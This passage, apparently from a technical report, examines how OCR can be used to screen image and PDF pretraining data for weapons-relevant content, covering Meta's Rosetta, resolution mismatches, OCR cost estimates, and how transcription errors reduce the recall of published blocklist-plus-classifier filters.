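It is probably better to use the box count to choose an OCR method. An image with a few large words can go to a recogniser designed for signs and posters. One with 100 boxes or more is likely to be a page, a dense slide or a screenshot of a document, and should go to one of the document models described earlier. In LAION-2B, roughly 40 million images would go to the document models, which need more compute.

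Detection is also more reliable than recognition on web images. In Maini and colleagues' sample, 199 images had text related to the caption. The OCR-based filter, which looked for five matching characters in a row, missed 29 of them, some because the recogniser misread text that the detector had found. The OCR software dated from 2023 or earlier, and a current model would probably do better, but these errors are still a reason to record the number of text boxes detected as well as the transcript. If the detector finds 60 words and the recogniser returns five, the image needs another attempt.

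### Rosetta, Facebook's OCR system for moderation

Facebook, now Meta, faced a similar problem when moderating its social networks. Users posted hate speech as text inside images, where classifiers for written posts couldn't find it. The company built Rosetta, which reads the text in uploaded images and passes it to other classifiers. Borisyuk, Gordo and Sivakumar (2018) explain the design in *Rosetta*, and a Facebook engineering blog post, also titled *Rosetta* (2018), describes how the company used it.

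An uploaded image passes through these steps:

1. The image joins a queue, and a server takes it when it has capacity.
2. A simple classifier estimates the probability that the image contains text. Images below a threshold go no further.
3. The software shrinks the image to 800 pixels on its longest side, and a detector draws a box around each word.
4. The software cuts out the words and resizes each crop to a height of 32 pixels. A recogniser turns each crop into a string of characters.
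5. A database stores the words and their positions.
6. Other programs use the text to find content that breaks Facebook's rules, including hate speech in several languages, or to improve photo search.

The recogniser predicts characters without a fixed dictionary. Facebook needed this to read web and email addresses, and it would also help with chemical names that a dictionary might not contain.

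Facebook's OCR system, Rosetta, processed more than a billion public images and video frames a day on ordinary processors. At that rate, it could read all of LAION-2B in about two days. This shows that OCR is possible at the scale of a training corpus, but we can't tell what it would cost because Facebook doesn't say how many machines it used.

The engineers made several compromises to reach that speed. Their detector first proposes areas that might contain a word and then checks each one. They cut the proposals from 1,000 to 100, which doubled detection speed with a small loss of accuracy. Each detected word comes from one proposal, so Rosetta could find at most 100 words in an image. That is enough for a joke printed over a photo, but a page of a laboratory manual may have 400 words. A developer who copies the design for hazard screening should raise this limit or send dense images to a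 document model.

The team also found that a detector needs training images like the ones it will process. They began with artificial images made by printing random words over photos, then added a public collection of street signs and other text in everyday scenes. Finally, they used images that people had labelled for them. The final detector scored 57% higher than one trained only on artificial images. For hazard screening, the equivalent would be a labelled set of harmless slides, diagrams and screenshots.

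Borisyuk and colleagues report most of their results as changes from a baseline, so it is hard to tell how many words Rosetta missed. They do show that many mistakes were minor. With capitalization ignored, the loss of recall was about a third smaller when they also accepted words with one wrong character. Neither account reports how much harmful content the later classifiers caught. Rosetta is therefore good evidence for the engineering but only weak evidence for the recall a weapons filter would achieve, particularly because a laboratory procedure is much longer than the hate speech in a meme, which is often a single sentence.

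### Adding OCR text to captions

Meta used OCR again when it prepared image data for Llama 3, this time to improve training. It removed poor captions and duplicate images, adjusted the mix of subjects, and then extracted the text in each image and joined it to the caption. Adding this text greatly improved the model on tasks such as understanding documents.

Adding the OCR text to an image's caption also allows a developer to screen it for hazardous content. A slide originally captioned "Week 3, buffer preparation" now has a caption that also includes "8 g sodium chloride" and the rest of the recipe. The developer can run an ordinary text classifier on the longer caption without building a separate system for images. When the classifier flags a caption, the developer must remove the image as well, because the model can still learn from the pixels.

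*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes safety checks on the training images for child sexual abuse material and other sexual or violent content. Meta also blurred faces. These checks examine what an image depicts, so a photograph of a typed procedure would pass. But the words in such a photograph were already in its caption, and Meta could have scored them for hazardous content with little extra work.

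If developers train on the OCR transcripts instead of discarding them after scoring, a page with a hazardous procedure that the filter misses also becomes more dangerous, because the model receives the procedure as text as well as an image.

Meta froze Llama 3's language model during image training, so anything the system learned from images is stored in the image encoder and the new layers connecting that encoder to the language model. This guaranteed that performance on text-only tasks wouldn't change. It also means that developers can't use text questions alone to test what the system learned from its training images.

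Other developers have put image text into training data in similar ways:

| Report | What the developers did | What a hazard filter could score |
|---|---|---|
| *xGen-MM (BLIP-3)* (2024) | Added OCR text to captions for 200 million web images | The extended captions |
| *LongCat-Next* (2026) | Split videos into scenes and extracted text from speech and from key frames | The speech transcript and the OCR text |
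| *Mage-VL* (2026) | Wrote new, detailed captions that repeat visible text word for word where possible | The new captions |

LongCat-Next's method could be particularly useful for lecture recordings, where the speaker may explain a procedure while the quantities appear only on a slide. Running OCR on every frame would mostly reread the same slides, so it makes sense to choose one or two frames from each scene.

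The Mage-VL captions need more care because a model that describes an image may summarise a long passage or fill in words it can't read. The team checked its captioning instructions for accurate transcription over ten rounds of revision, which should reduce the problem. Developers who rewrite captions should score the originals too, since a rewritten caption may drop the only word that identified the subject.

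### How slides and screenshots differ from book pages

Web images usually contain much less text than a page of a book. *TextOCR* (2021), a collection of photos chosen for their text, averages 32 words per image. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) ran OCR on 980 images from science and maths tests and found English words in 43% of them, mostly short labels such as axis titles. A classifier trained on articles may not reliably classify fragments such as "0.24 g" and an arrow.

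Much of the text in an image has nothing to do with its subject. Screenshots include menus, buttons, the time and the names of other open files, and many photos have a watermark. If OCR reads the recipe on a student's phone as "Reply Share 8 g sodium Save chloride Follow", a blocklist search for "sodium chloride" fails even though every letter is correct. The positions of the text boxes can help, because menus tend to run along the edges of the screen and the main text is usually in the middle.

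An author may spread one procedure over several slides. One slide might name the four salts in a buffer, another the amounts and a third the pH, so each could get a low hazard score on its own. The pages of a PDF or presentation file are already in order, but if a website shows every slide as a separate image, the developer should save each image's page address and position to join the slides before scoring.

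Many image datasets store each image with its own caption and no link to its neighbours, which makes it harder to screen a slide deck as a whole. Llama 3's resampling step may also keep some slides from a deck and drop others. If the deck describes a hazardous procedure, the model then trains on only part of it, but a filter that runs after resampling also checks only that part. It is safer to score the whole deck before sampling and remove every slide if the combined text is hazardous.

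### Comparing the sizes that OCR and the model receive

Developers shrink large images to save compute during training. A page may therefore be easy to read in the original file but too small to read in the copy that the model receives. The height of the text after shrinking is:

text height in the copy = text height in the original × (longest side of the copy ÷ longest side of the original)

The first stage of Llama 3's training fitted each image into at most four tiles of 336 by 336 pixels. A slide or an A4 page is largest when the tiles form a square of 672 by 672 pixels. The table compares this with Rosetta's 800-pixel limit and the 1,540 pixels LightOn used for its first OCR model.

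| Image | Text height in the original | At 672 pixels | At 800 pixels | At 1,540 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide (1,920 × 1,080), main text | 40 px | 14.0 px | 16.7 px | 32.1 px |
| Same slide, small label | 16 px | 5.6 px | 6.7 px | 12.8 px |
| A4 scan (2,480 × 3,508), 10-point type | 42 px | 8.0 px | 9.6 px | 18.4 px |

These heights are for full lines of type. A lower-case letter such as "e" is about half as tall, so it would be about four pixels tall on the A4 page at 672 pixels. For comparison, *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a video dataset made for research on hard-to-read text. Half of its frames have text under 20 pixels tall, and the median height falls to 10.9 pixels in the last frame of each video.

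The height at which text becomes unreadable varies with font, blur and contrast. A developer can find the approximate limit for its own model by shrinking harmless pages step by step and asking the model to transcribe them. Based on the figures above, Llama 3 in its first stage of image training could probably read the main text of the slide but not much of the A4 page.

Pages that the model can't read may become readable later, which is a reason to run OCR on them too. In a second stage of training, on about 500 million images, Meta increased the size of the tiles to improve performance on infographics and similar material. Even if the model can't read a page as an image, it can receive the text through the caption if a developer runs OCR on the original A4 scan and adds the transcript.

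The opposite mismatch is worse for safety. If a developer runs OCR on 800-pixel copies but trains the model on 1,540-pixel copies, the type on the A4 page is 9.6 pixels tall for the OCR software and 18.4 for the model, so the model may be able to read a procedure that the filter missed. LightOn's tests with larger images, described earlier, show how much resolution can matter for small print. The *xGen-MM (BLIP-3)* team also got more complete and accurate text when it ran OCR on high-resolution images, with both sides longer than 512 pixels.

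A developer should therefore never have the OCR software read a smaller copy than the model will receive in any stage of training, and should use the original file if possible. A step that only checks whether an image contains text can use a smaller copy, because detecting text takes less detail than reading it. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* shrank its test images to at most 512 pixels, and OCR still found English words in 422 of the 423 images that had them, although the paper didn't check whether all the words were correct.

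For large images, the detector can work on a small copy and the recogniser on the original. For an 800-pixel-wide copy of the 1,920-pixel-wide slide, the software can multiply the coordinates of each box by 2.4 and cut the word out of the original, where the main text is still 40 pixels tall. The developer should check on a sample that the detector also finds small labels, because the ones in the table are less than seven pixels tall in the copy.

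## Estimating what OCR costs per page and per corpus

An open OCR model on a rented GPU can read a million pages for less than $200. But a training corpus can contain billions of pages, so the total can reach millions of dollars. Less of that money counts as a safety cost if the developer would have run OCR anyway to get training text.

### Prices and speeds

For a model on rented hardware, *DharmaOCR* (2026) gives a simple formula:

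cost per million pages = 1,000,000 × seconds per page × (hourly price ÷ 3,600)

RolmOCR processed 5.17 pages a second in Hugging Face's tests, apparently on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, a million pages take about 53.7 GPU-hours, which would cost about $161 if an H100 rents for $3 an hour.

An asterisk in the table marks prices worked out this way, assuming $3 per H100-hour and $0.05 per hour for one processor core. The other 2026 prices come from Poznanski and colleagues, *DharmaOCR*, and *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (2026). The two 2025 prices without an asterisk come from the first olmOCR paper.

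| Method | Hardware or service | Date | Speed | Cost per million pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pypdfium2 | AWS c7a processor | 2025 | 0.0043 s a page | $0.06* |
| PyMuPDF4LLM | AWS c7a processor | 2025 | 0.19 s a page | $2.60* |
| Docling, quantised, layout model only | AWS c7a processor | 2025 | 1.39 s a page | $19* |
| LightOnOCR-1B | H100 | 2025 | 5.71 pages a second | $146* |
| RolmOCR | H100 | 2025 | 5.17 pages a second | $161* |
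| olmOCR, first version | Rented GPU | 2025 | – | $176 |
| olmOCR 2 | H100 | July 2026 | 3,500 tokens a second | $165 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | Rented GPU | July 2026 | – | $167 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | Rented GPU | July 2026 | – | $315 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | July 2026 | – | $1,042 |
| Google Vision, Amazon Textract | Cloud OCR | March 2026 | – | $1,500 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | July 2026 | – | $6,112 |
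| GPT-4o, batch price | OpenAI | 2025 | – | $6,240 |
| Azure Document Intelligence | Cloud OCR | October 2026 | 10.4 s for a single page | About $10,000 |

Hugging Face doesn't give the size of its AWS machine, so the first three prices are also based on the assumption that each test used one core. This fits the team's remark that pipelines like Docling process less than one page per second per core.

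A team without GPUs can pay a hosting company to run olmOCR 2. The three hosts that Poznanski and colleagues list in their repository charge $0.07 to $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.15 to $0.20 per million output tokens. If a page takes 2,000 input tokens and 700 output tokens, a million pages cost between $245 and $340.

#### Errors in published figures

Some published OCR prices are given for the wrong number of pages, and anyone who copies them could be wrong by a factor of 100. Poznanski and colleagues label their 2026 prices as the cost of 10,000 pages, but in their repository they list a cost of less than $200 per million pages. The repository figure must be right. At $3 an hour, $165 pays for 55 H100-hours, in which the model can produce 693 million tokens. That averages a plausible 693 tokens a page over a million pages, but 69,300 a page over 10,000.

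LightOn claims that its first model costs less than $0.01 per 1,000 pages. At the speed it reports, that would require renting an H100 for about 20 cents an hour. At $3 an hour, 1,000 pages would cost nearly 15 cents. Hugging Face also lists Docling's 1.39 seconds a page in a second table, under the heading "Pages / sec". The heading can't be right, because the number fell from 2.5 when the team made the software faster.

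#### Single pages and batches

Timings for single pages can be just as misleading, because a GPU working on a corpus reads many pages at once. *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* found that olmOCR 2 took 12.2 seconds to read one page. At $3 an hour, the formula then gives about $10,200 per million pages, some 60 times the price in the table. A developer should instead time a batch of several thousand pages from its own collection.

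Even batch timings vary with the set-up. LightOn reports that its model ran 1.73 times as fast as DeepSeek-OCR and 2.67 times as fast as PaddleOCR-VL on the same GPU. This implies a cost per million pages of about $250 for DeepSeek-OCR and $390 for PaddleOCR-VL, well above the $167 and $315 in the table.

#### When processors cost more than GPUs

Ordinary processors cost less per hour than GPUs but can cost more per page. *Layout-Guided Masking for GROBID* (2026) timed Docling's standard pipeline, which does more work than the layout model that Hugging Face ran. A million scientific papers cost $9,500 to $10,800 on ordinary processors and $3,090 to $3,645 on a GPU. If the papers averaged 13 pages, the processor price is at least $730 per million pages, about four times olmOCR's. Docling would run faster on born-digital files with its OCR switched off, according to the paper. For screening,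 a developer should use either a very light parser on ordinary processors or a GPU.

#### Dense and difficult pages

Dense pages can cost more to OCR than average ones. The *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) ran both Tesseract and a VLM on historical newspapers, and estimated that the whole collection would take 1,650 hours on a rented machine with eight L40S GPUs, at about $15 an hour. A batch of 200 issues took 87 minutes on average, so each issue cost about 11 cents. OCR took roughly half of that time. If an issue has eight pages, OCR alone costs about $7,000 per million pages.

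Those timings also show how much time it takes to read difficult scans twice, as an earlier section recommended. Tesseract took 16.5 minutes a batch and the VLM took 28.6, so running both took 58% longer than running the VLM alone.

### A worked example with 1.29 billion PDFs

FinePDFs started from about 1.29 billion complete files. Hugging Face doesn't report how many pages they contain, but the smaller CCpdf collection has 14.5 million pages in 1.1 million files, or about 13 per file. At that average, the FinePDFs files would contain about 17 billion pages. Running OCR on all of them would cost about $3 million at the first olmOCR's rate, or take about 900,000 H100-hours at RolmOCR's speed.

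The average length is the weakest assumption. CCpdf came from a single crawl, and the 250 documents that Hugging Face used to time its parsers averaged only six pages. The table shows how the estimate changes with file length and the share of files sent to OCR.

| Assumption | Pages | H100-hours | Cost at $176 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 pages a file, OCR on every file | 17.0 billion | 914,000 | $3.0 million |
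| 6 pages a file, OCR on every file | 7.8 billion | 421,000 | $1.4 million |
| 20 pages a file, OCR on every file | 25.8 billion | 1,386,000 | $4.5 million |
| 13 pages a file, OCR on the 368.8 million files that Hugging Face chose | 4.9 billion | 261,000 | $0.86 million |
| 13 pages a file, OCR only on the 13% of files that need it | 2.2 billion | 118,000 | $0.39 million |

The 13% in the last row comes from applying the rates in Hugging Face's labelled sample to the complete and re-downloaded files separately.

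*RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev et al., 2026) supports the first row. It describes a dataset built from 26 crawls of German academic websites. OCR on 15.0 million PDFs took about 10,000 H100-hours, or 2.4 seconds of GPU time per file. At that rate, 1.29 billion files would need about 860,000 hours, close to the estimate above. This calculation doesn't require a page count. The agreement may be partly luck, since the team used a different OCR model and academic PDFs may be longer than most.

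The choice of method affects the cost more than any of these assumptions. The same 17 billion pages would cost about $26 million with Google Vision at its list price and $104 million with GPT-4.1. A buyer of that size would presumably get a discount, but the discount would have to be very large to bring the cost down to that of an open model.

These amounts are easier to judge next to the compute used for training. The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* uses 23.4 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ here. An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 2.3 million hours. OCR on every PDF in the FinePDFs collection would therefore add roughly 40% to the compute for pretraining a model like Beam, and OCR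 on only the files that Hugging Face chose would add about 11%. The share would be smaller for a much larger model, because the compute for OCR depends on the number of pages and not on the model being trained.

The page rates also leave out downloading, storage and rendering. Hugging Face re-downloaded 137 million PDFs, which took up 826 terabytes, or about 6 MB each. During the project, the team discovered that its cloud provider charged for this traffic when it passed through the network gateway, so it moved the downloads to machines that bypassed the gateway.

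### Why OCR costs more than classification

The text classifier adds little to the cost of OCR. O'Brien and colleagues filtered 550 billion tokens in about 1.5 days on 80 H100s, which is 2,880 GPU-hours, or about 5 GPU-hours per billion tokens. At 700 tokens per page, RolmOCR takes about 77 GPU-hours to produce a billion tokens, around 15 times as many.

Even 2,880 hours is probably more than the classifier needed. A blocklist running on ordinary processors first cleared about 92% of the documents. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the classifier used 0.83% of the arithmetic operations needed to train one of their models. By the rule of thumb above, an H100 could do that work in about 130 hours, so the GPUs were probably idle or underused for most of the run.

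The gap arises because RolmOCR, with 7 billion parameters, is many times larger than O'Brien and colleagues' classifier. RolmOCR also needs a separate pass for every token it generates, while the classifier scores a whole passage in one pass.

Idahl and colleagues used 10,000 H100-hours for OCR on one collection and about 2,000 to label its text with a 4-billion-parameter model for 18 properties, including content safety. The labelling covered all 314 billion tokens, including web pages, and the PDFs account for 85 billion of these, so OCR took about 118 GPU-hours per billion tokens and labelling about six. If the model truncated long documents, a hazard filter that scored them in full would need more GPU-hours than this labelling did. A quarter of the tokens are in documents of more than 131,000 tokens.

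In the newspaper project, each batch took 87 minutes, and classifying the text took one of them. That classifier wasn't designed to detect hazards, but a hazard classifier of similar size should take about as long.

A developer therefore saves little by choosing a cheaper classifier. A larger one that catches more hazardous pages could use several times as much compute and still cost less than the OCR.

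### OCR for training text and OCR for screening alone

A developer that already runs OCR to get training text has paid most of the cost before screening starts. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, Ai2 collected 238 million PDFs, and 160 million remained after pre-filtering and OCR. At 13 pages a file, OCR on those 160 million files took about 113,000 H100-hours at RolmOCR's speed. The finished dataset has roughly a trillion tokens, and scoring all of them at O'Brien and colleagues' rate would take about 5,200 GPU-hours. Screening for hazards would therefore add less than 5% to the GPU time.

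If a developer trains on page images and discards each transcript after scoring it, the whole cost of OCR is a screening cost. For the files that Hugging Face sent to OCR, this would take about 261,000 H100-hours and cost roughly $0.8 million.

Even in an image corpus, born-digital pages are much cheaper to screen than text in scans and pictures. Running pypdfium2 on the other 918.5 million files would take about 14,500 core-hours and cost around $700, so cost is not a good reason to leave their text layers unscreened.

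Many developers fall between these two cases. A developer that adds OCR text to image captions, as Meta did for Llama 3, has already paid to transcribe those images and would pay extra only to run OCR on its other images.

### Ways to reduce the bill

Deduplication saves the most when it happens before OCR. Idahl and colleagues' crawls captured 84.9 million PDFs, of which only 15.0 million were distinct. Removing exact copies first cut the number of files by 82%. Otherwise, OCR would have taken around 57,000 H100-hours instead of 10,000.

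Most collections will save less, because few developers crawl the same websites 26 times. Hugging Face removed only about 12% of its PDFs as exact copies or corrupt files before extraction. After extraction, it found that about half of the remaining documents had the same text as another document. For born-digital files, a developer could extract the text with pypdfium2, remove the duplicates, and then run a slower parser such as Docling on the rest. For scans, the developer could compare the rendered page images and reuse a transcript when every page matches, though this won't catch two separate scans of the same book.

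A developer should also store each transcript and hazard score under a fingerprint of the original file, so they can be reused when the same file appears in the next version of the corpus. If the classifier has changed since then, the developer should rescore the saved transcript but doesn't need to pay for OCR again.

Routing cuts the OCR bill in the FinePDFs example from $3.0 million to $0.86 million. Hugging Face's router handled 7.8 documents a second, so routing 1.16 billion files would take about 41,000 hours and cost around $2,000 if the router ran on one core. Processing the remaining files with Docling would add about $230,000. The total would be about $1.1 million, nearly two-thirds less than the original $3.0 million.

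Reducing the OCR share further brings smaller savings, about another $470,000 with a perfect router. A real router that sends fewer files to OCR will also miss more scans.

**Selecting the training data first** can also lower the cost of OCR. Ai2 dropped about a third of its 160 million documents after OCR, when it removed near-duplicates, personal data and low-quality text. Some of those filters need the text, but others may not. A developer that plans to use a tenth of its PDFs should choose them before running OCR, then transcribe each chosen file in full.

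Text detection reduces the number of web images that need OCR, as routing does for PDFs. At olmOCR 2's rate, running OCR on all 1.99 billion images in LAION-2B would cost about $328,000. Running it only on the 1.08 billion that contain text would cost about $178,000, plus the cost of detection.

Most of these images have only a few words and don't need a document model. *Efficient OCR for Building a Diverse Digital History* (2023) describes a small recogniser that read 1,000 lines of newspaper text in about 17 seconds on four processor cores, for $0.0009. If a typical image with text has five lines, the recogniser could read a billion images for less than $5,000. olmOCR 2 could read the 40 million or so images with more than 100 words for about $6,600. The small recogniser's cost is based on 2023 prices, and it was built for newspapers, so it may do badly on memes and screenshots, but the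 saving is large enough to justify a test.

Developers who use a cloud service should check what it bills as one unit. Google charges by the image, so developers whose pipeline cuts a page into lines and uploads each one pay for every line. The 2023 paper estimates that reading the Library of Congress's Chronicling America newspapers this way would cost more than $23 million.

**Faster software** can reduce the bill without changing the model. Hugging Face ran RolmOCR on three inference engines, the programs that schedule a model's work on a GPU. The slowest processed 3.04 pages a second and the fastest 4.1. The team then added a check that stops repetition loops, which raised the speed to 5.17. For 17 billion pages, going from 3.04 to 5.17 pages a second saves about 640,000 H100-hours, or $1.9 million. Part of that saving should go towards rereading the pages where the check stopped a loop.

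## Working out how OCR errors change a hazard classifier's decisions

A blocklist needs exact spelling, while a classifier can tolerate some mistakes. When a filter sends only blocklist matches to the classifier, a misspelt term can stop a page from reaching it.

### Two published filters

The two best-documented filters for weapons-relevant text come from O'Brien and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic.

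#### The *Deep Ignorance* filter

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. They took their examples from the papers behind WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose questions stand in for more dangerous knowledge. The collection has 24,453 papers on the unwanted topics and 66,360 on general biology.

To build the blocklist, the team gave 15,231 of the unwanted papers to Llama 3.3 70B, a general-purpose language model, and asked for scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. The model then checked that each term was relevant on its own. The team also dropped terms that were common in general biology, which left 6,178.

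The full filter has three steps:

1. A program searches each document for the terms. Documents with fewer than two matches stay in the corpus.
2. ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, scores the rest. It can take 8,192 tokens at once, so the software divides longer documents into chunks.
3. The software removes a document if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

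On test documents from the WMDP-Bio collection, the blocklist alone had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 58.3%. After the team added web pages labelled by Llama, recall was 98.2% and precision was 44.0%.

The second recall figure adds little evidence, because the team chose those web pages from pages the blocklist had already flagged. Adding 1,027 hazardous pages with 100% recall is enough to raise the total from 98.0% to 98.2%. The blocklist's recall of about 98% therefore applies to scientific papers and machine-written versions of them, and its recall on ordinary web pages is unknown.

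O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens with more science. They compared the full filter with a stricter version that removes every document with two matches. The table shows accuracy on two versions of the WMDP-Bio test and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In the "no options shown" version, the model doesn't see the four answers together, so it can't compare them. Random guessing would score 25% on all three tests.

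| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, no options shown | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

All three filtered models scored close to chance when they weren't given the options. Adding the classifier barely changed their scores, although it returned many harmless documents to the corpus.

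#### Anthropic's filter

Chen and colleagues compared six methods, which fall into five types. The last column of the table is an inference from how each type works, not a result from their experiments.

| Type | How it scores a document | Likely effect of OCR errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model learns from labelled examples | Tolerates scattered errors if most of the passage is readable |
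| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet compares the document with written rules | Probably the most tolerant, because a large model can often work out a misspelt word |
| Holdout loss | Software checks whether a model specialised in harmful text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does | Errors make the text harder for both models to predict, which may hide the difference |
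| FastText | A very small model weighs words and pairs of neighbouring words | One wrong word also spoils the pairs on either side |
| Named entities | Software measures how densely listed names appear | Any wrong character breaks the match |

No labelled documents existed, so the team used Claude to write them. The harmless ones answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the harmful ones answered questions from WMDP. The prompted classifier had an F1 score of 0.96 on these documents, and the fine-tuned one had 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so the team used the fine-tuned classifier to scan the corpus.

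Chen and colleagues also tried adding the prompted classifier as a second step. This made the filter worse, and a model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on the harmful test than one trained on unfiltered text. They suggest that real documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones. This could be a bigger problem for a classifier run on OCR text, since transcripts with missing words and broken tables are even less like Claude's answers.

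The final filter used the fine-tuned classifier alone, with a threshold of 0.939. It cut accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

Chen and colleagues don't describe testing their filter on OCR text, and neither do O'Brien and colleagues in their account of building and evaluating theirs. To estimate how either filter would perform on scans, a developer has to reason from what is known about OCR errors and how each kind of filter works.

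### How often a blocklist term survives OCR

A blocklist term matches only if OCR gets all of its characters right. If each character has the same chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance for a term of *n* characters is:

P(term survives) = (1 − CER)ⁿ

We use the character error rate (CER) as the chance of an error at each character. The table shows the formula's results for four harmless terms.

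| Term | Characters | 1% CER | 2% CER | 5% CER | 10% CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| buffer | 6 | 94% | 89% | 74% | 53% |
| sodium chloride | 15 | 86% | 74% | 46% | 21% |
| monopotassium phosphate | 23 | 79% | 63% | 31% | 9% |
| Dulbecco's modified Eagle medium | 32 | 72% | 52% | 19% | 3% |

The last of these, a common liquid for growing cells, is on O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist. They print a random sample of 100 terms from the list, and half have 15 characters or fewer, so "sodium chloride", which has 15, is a reasonable example of a typical term's length.

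A document usually contains more than one term, and the *Deep Ignorance* filter needs only two matches. If *k* is the number of times that blocklist terms occur in a document and *p* is the chance that each occurrence survives, then:

P(at least two survive) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ − kp(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

The next table uses 15-character terms.

| Occurrences in the document | 2% CER | 5% CER | 10% CER |
|---|---|---|---|
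| 2 | 55% | 21% | 4% |
| 3 | 83% | 45% | 11% |
| 5 | 98% | 76% | 27% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 98% | 64% |
| 20 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 94% |

OCR errors affect short documents much more than long ones. At a CER of 10%, a manual with 20 occurrences would still reach the classifier 94% of the time, but a slide or screenshot with only two would rarely reach it. Screenshots are often sharper than old scans, but that may not compensate for having so few terms. Even at a CER of 1%, OCR reads both terms in a two-term screenshot correctly only 74% of the time.

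O'Brien and colleagues describe the rule as "two or more" terms in some places and "more than two" in another. Requiring three matches instead of two lowers the chance that a document with five occurrences meets the rule from 98% to 88% at a CER of 2%, and from 27% to 6% at 10%.

They also don't specify whether a repeated term counts more than once. If each term counts only once, a manual that uses five terms four times each would have a 91% chance at a CER of 10%, slightly less than the 94% for 20 separate matches.

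The classifier never scores documents that the blocklist misses, so a better classifier can't recover them. Suppose a collection has 1,000 hazardous scans, each with five occurrences of blocklist terms. At a CER of 2%, the blocklist sends about 980 scans to the classifier, and if the classifier catches 95% of those, the filter removes about 931. At a CER of 10%, only about 270 reach the classifier, and if it catches 85% of those, the filter removes about 230. Almost all of the decline is due to the blocklist.

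### Why errors aren't independent

Real OCR errors tend to occur together, which can make the formula too pessimistic or too optimistic.

#### Errors within a word or page

A misread word often has several wrong characters, so a given number of character errors affects fewer words than the formula predicts. The English passages in *MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025), mostly from old newspapers, provide a rough check. They have a mean CER of 9.9% and a mean word error rate of 25.9%. At that CER, about 41% of five-letter words would contain at least one error if character errors were independent.

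A 15-character term is about as long as three such words. If each word survives 74.1% of the time, the term survives 0.741³ ≈ 41% of the time, about twice the formula's 21%. The chance that at least two of five occurrences survive is then 68% rather than 28%. These figures are approximate because GPT-3.5 corrected most of the English reference texts and may have missed some errors. They may also be too high for technical names, which are often harder for OCR than ordinary words, as with the Latin names in the bird book.

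Errors also concentrate on particular pages. Suppose 90% of the pages in a collection have a CER of 2% and the rest are almost unreadable, with a CER of 82%. The average CER is 10%. A readable page with five occurrences has a 98% chance of reaching the classifier, so about 88% of all pages with five occurrences would reach it. A developer who applied the formula to the average CER would expect only 27%.

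Repeating a term doesn't help if OCR can't read the page. Badamdorj, Ben-Shalom and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Search with Poor OCR*, ran Tesseract on typewritten German documents from the Nazi era, and it found no words on one very dark page. A manual photographed in poor light could likewise lose every occurrence of every term.

This is a reason to apply the survival formula to each page or group of pages separately and then average the results.

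#### Errors that recur

The formula assumes that each new occurrence of a term gives OCR another chance to read it correctly. That isn't true if a method misreads the same term every time. A VLM might always replace a rare name with a familiar one, for example, or a classical engine might never recognise a Greek letter.

Some OCR errors recur across many books. *Evaluating BERT-based Scientific Relation Classifiers for Scholarly Knowledge Graph Construction* (Jiang, D'Souza and colleagues, 2023) used a dictionary of 43,955 words that OCR had frequently misread in digitised English books. But OCR can also read the same word differently in different places. In Badamdorj and colleagues' collection, Tesseract read "Rosenstrasse", a street name, correctly in some places and as "Kosenstrasse" in another.

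The difference could be large for a long manual. In the earlier example, five terms that each appeared four times had a 91% chance of producing two different matches at a CER of 10%. If OCR reads each term either correctly every time or incorrectly every time, the chance is only 27%, however often the manual repeats the terms.

### Correct transcripts that fail to match

A term can fail to match even if OCR reads every character correctly. One of the sample terms on O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist is "interleukin 1β", the name of an immune system protein. Software that converted their paper to text wrote it as `interleukin $1\beta$`, using LaTeX notation for the Greek letter. The name looks right when the LaTeX is rendered, but a program searching for the original string finds no match.

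Many end-to-end OCR models, including some of the best, write formulas in LaTeX, which can cause a blocklist to miss them. For example, a model could transcribe monopotassium phosphate's formula, KH₂PO₄, as `KH$_2$PO$_4$`, which wouldn't match "KH2PO4" on a blocklist. The transcript could still get a perfect score on a benchmark with LaTeX references, because the benchmark doesn't test whether another program can find the term.

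Five of the 100 sample terms contain Greek letters. If the rest of the list is similar, about 300 of the 6,178 terms do, although a sample this small is consistent with anything from about 100 to 700.

An accurate transcript can also fail to match a blocklist term. The sample includes "importin alpha1" with the Greek letter spelled out, which wouldn't match a faithful transcript of "importin α1". It also includes "opaltm 7-color manual ihc kit", apparently from a brand name printed as "Opal™". Blocklists that developers make from converted papers can reproduce the way the conversion software writes such symbols, and may then fail on text from different software.

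Other common causes include:

- **Line breaks.** A hyphen at the end of a line turns "monopotassium" into "mono-" and "potassium".
- **Joined letters.** Some PDF text layers store the "fi" in "firefly" as a single character.
- **Table cells.** A long name may wrap onto a second line, which the OCR method puts in a separate cell.
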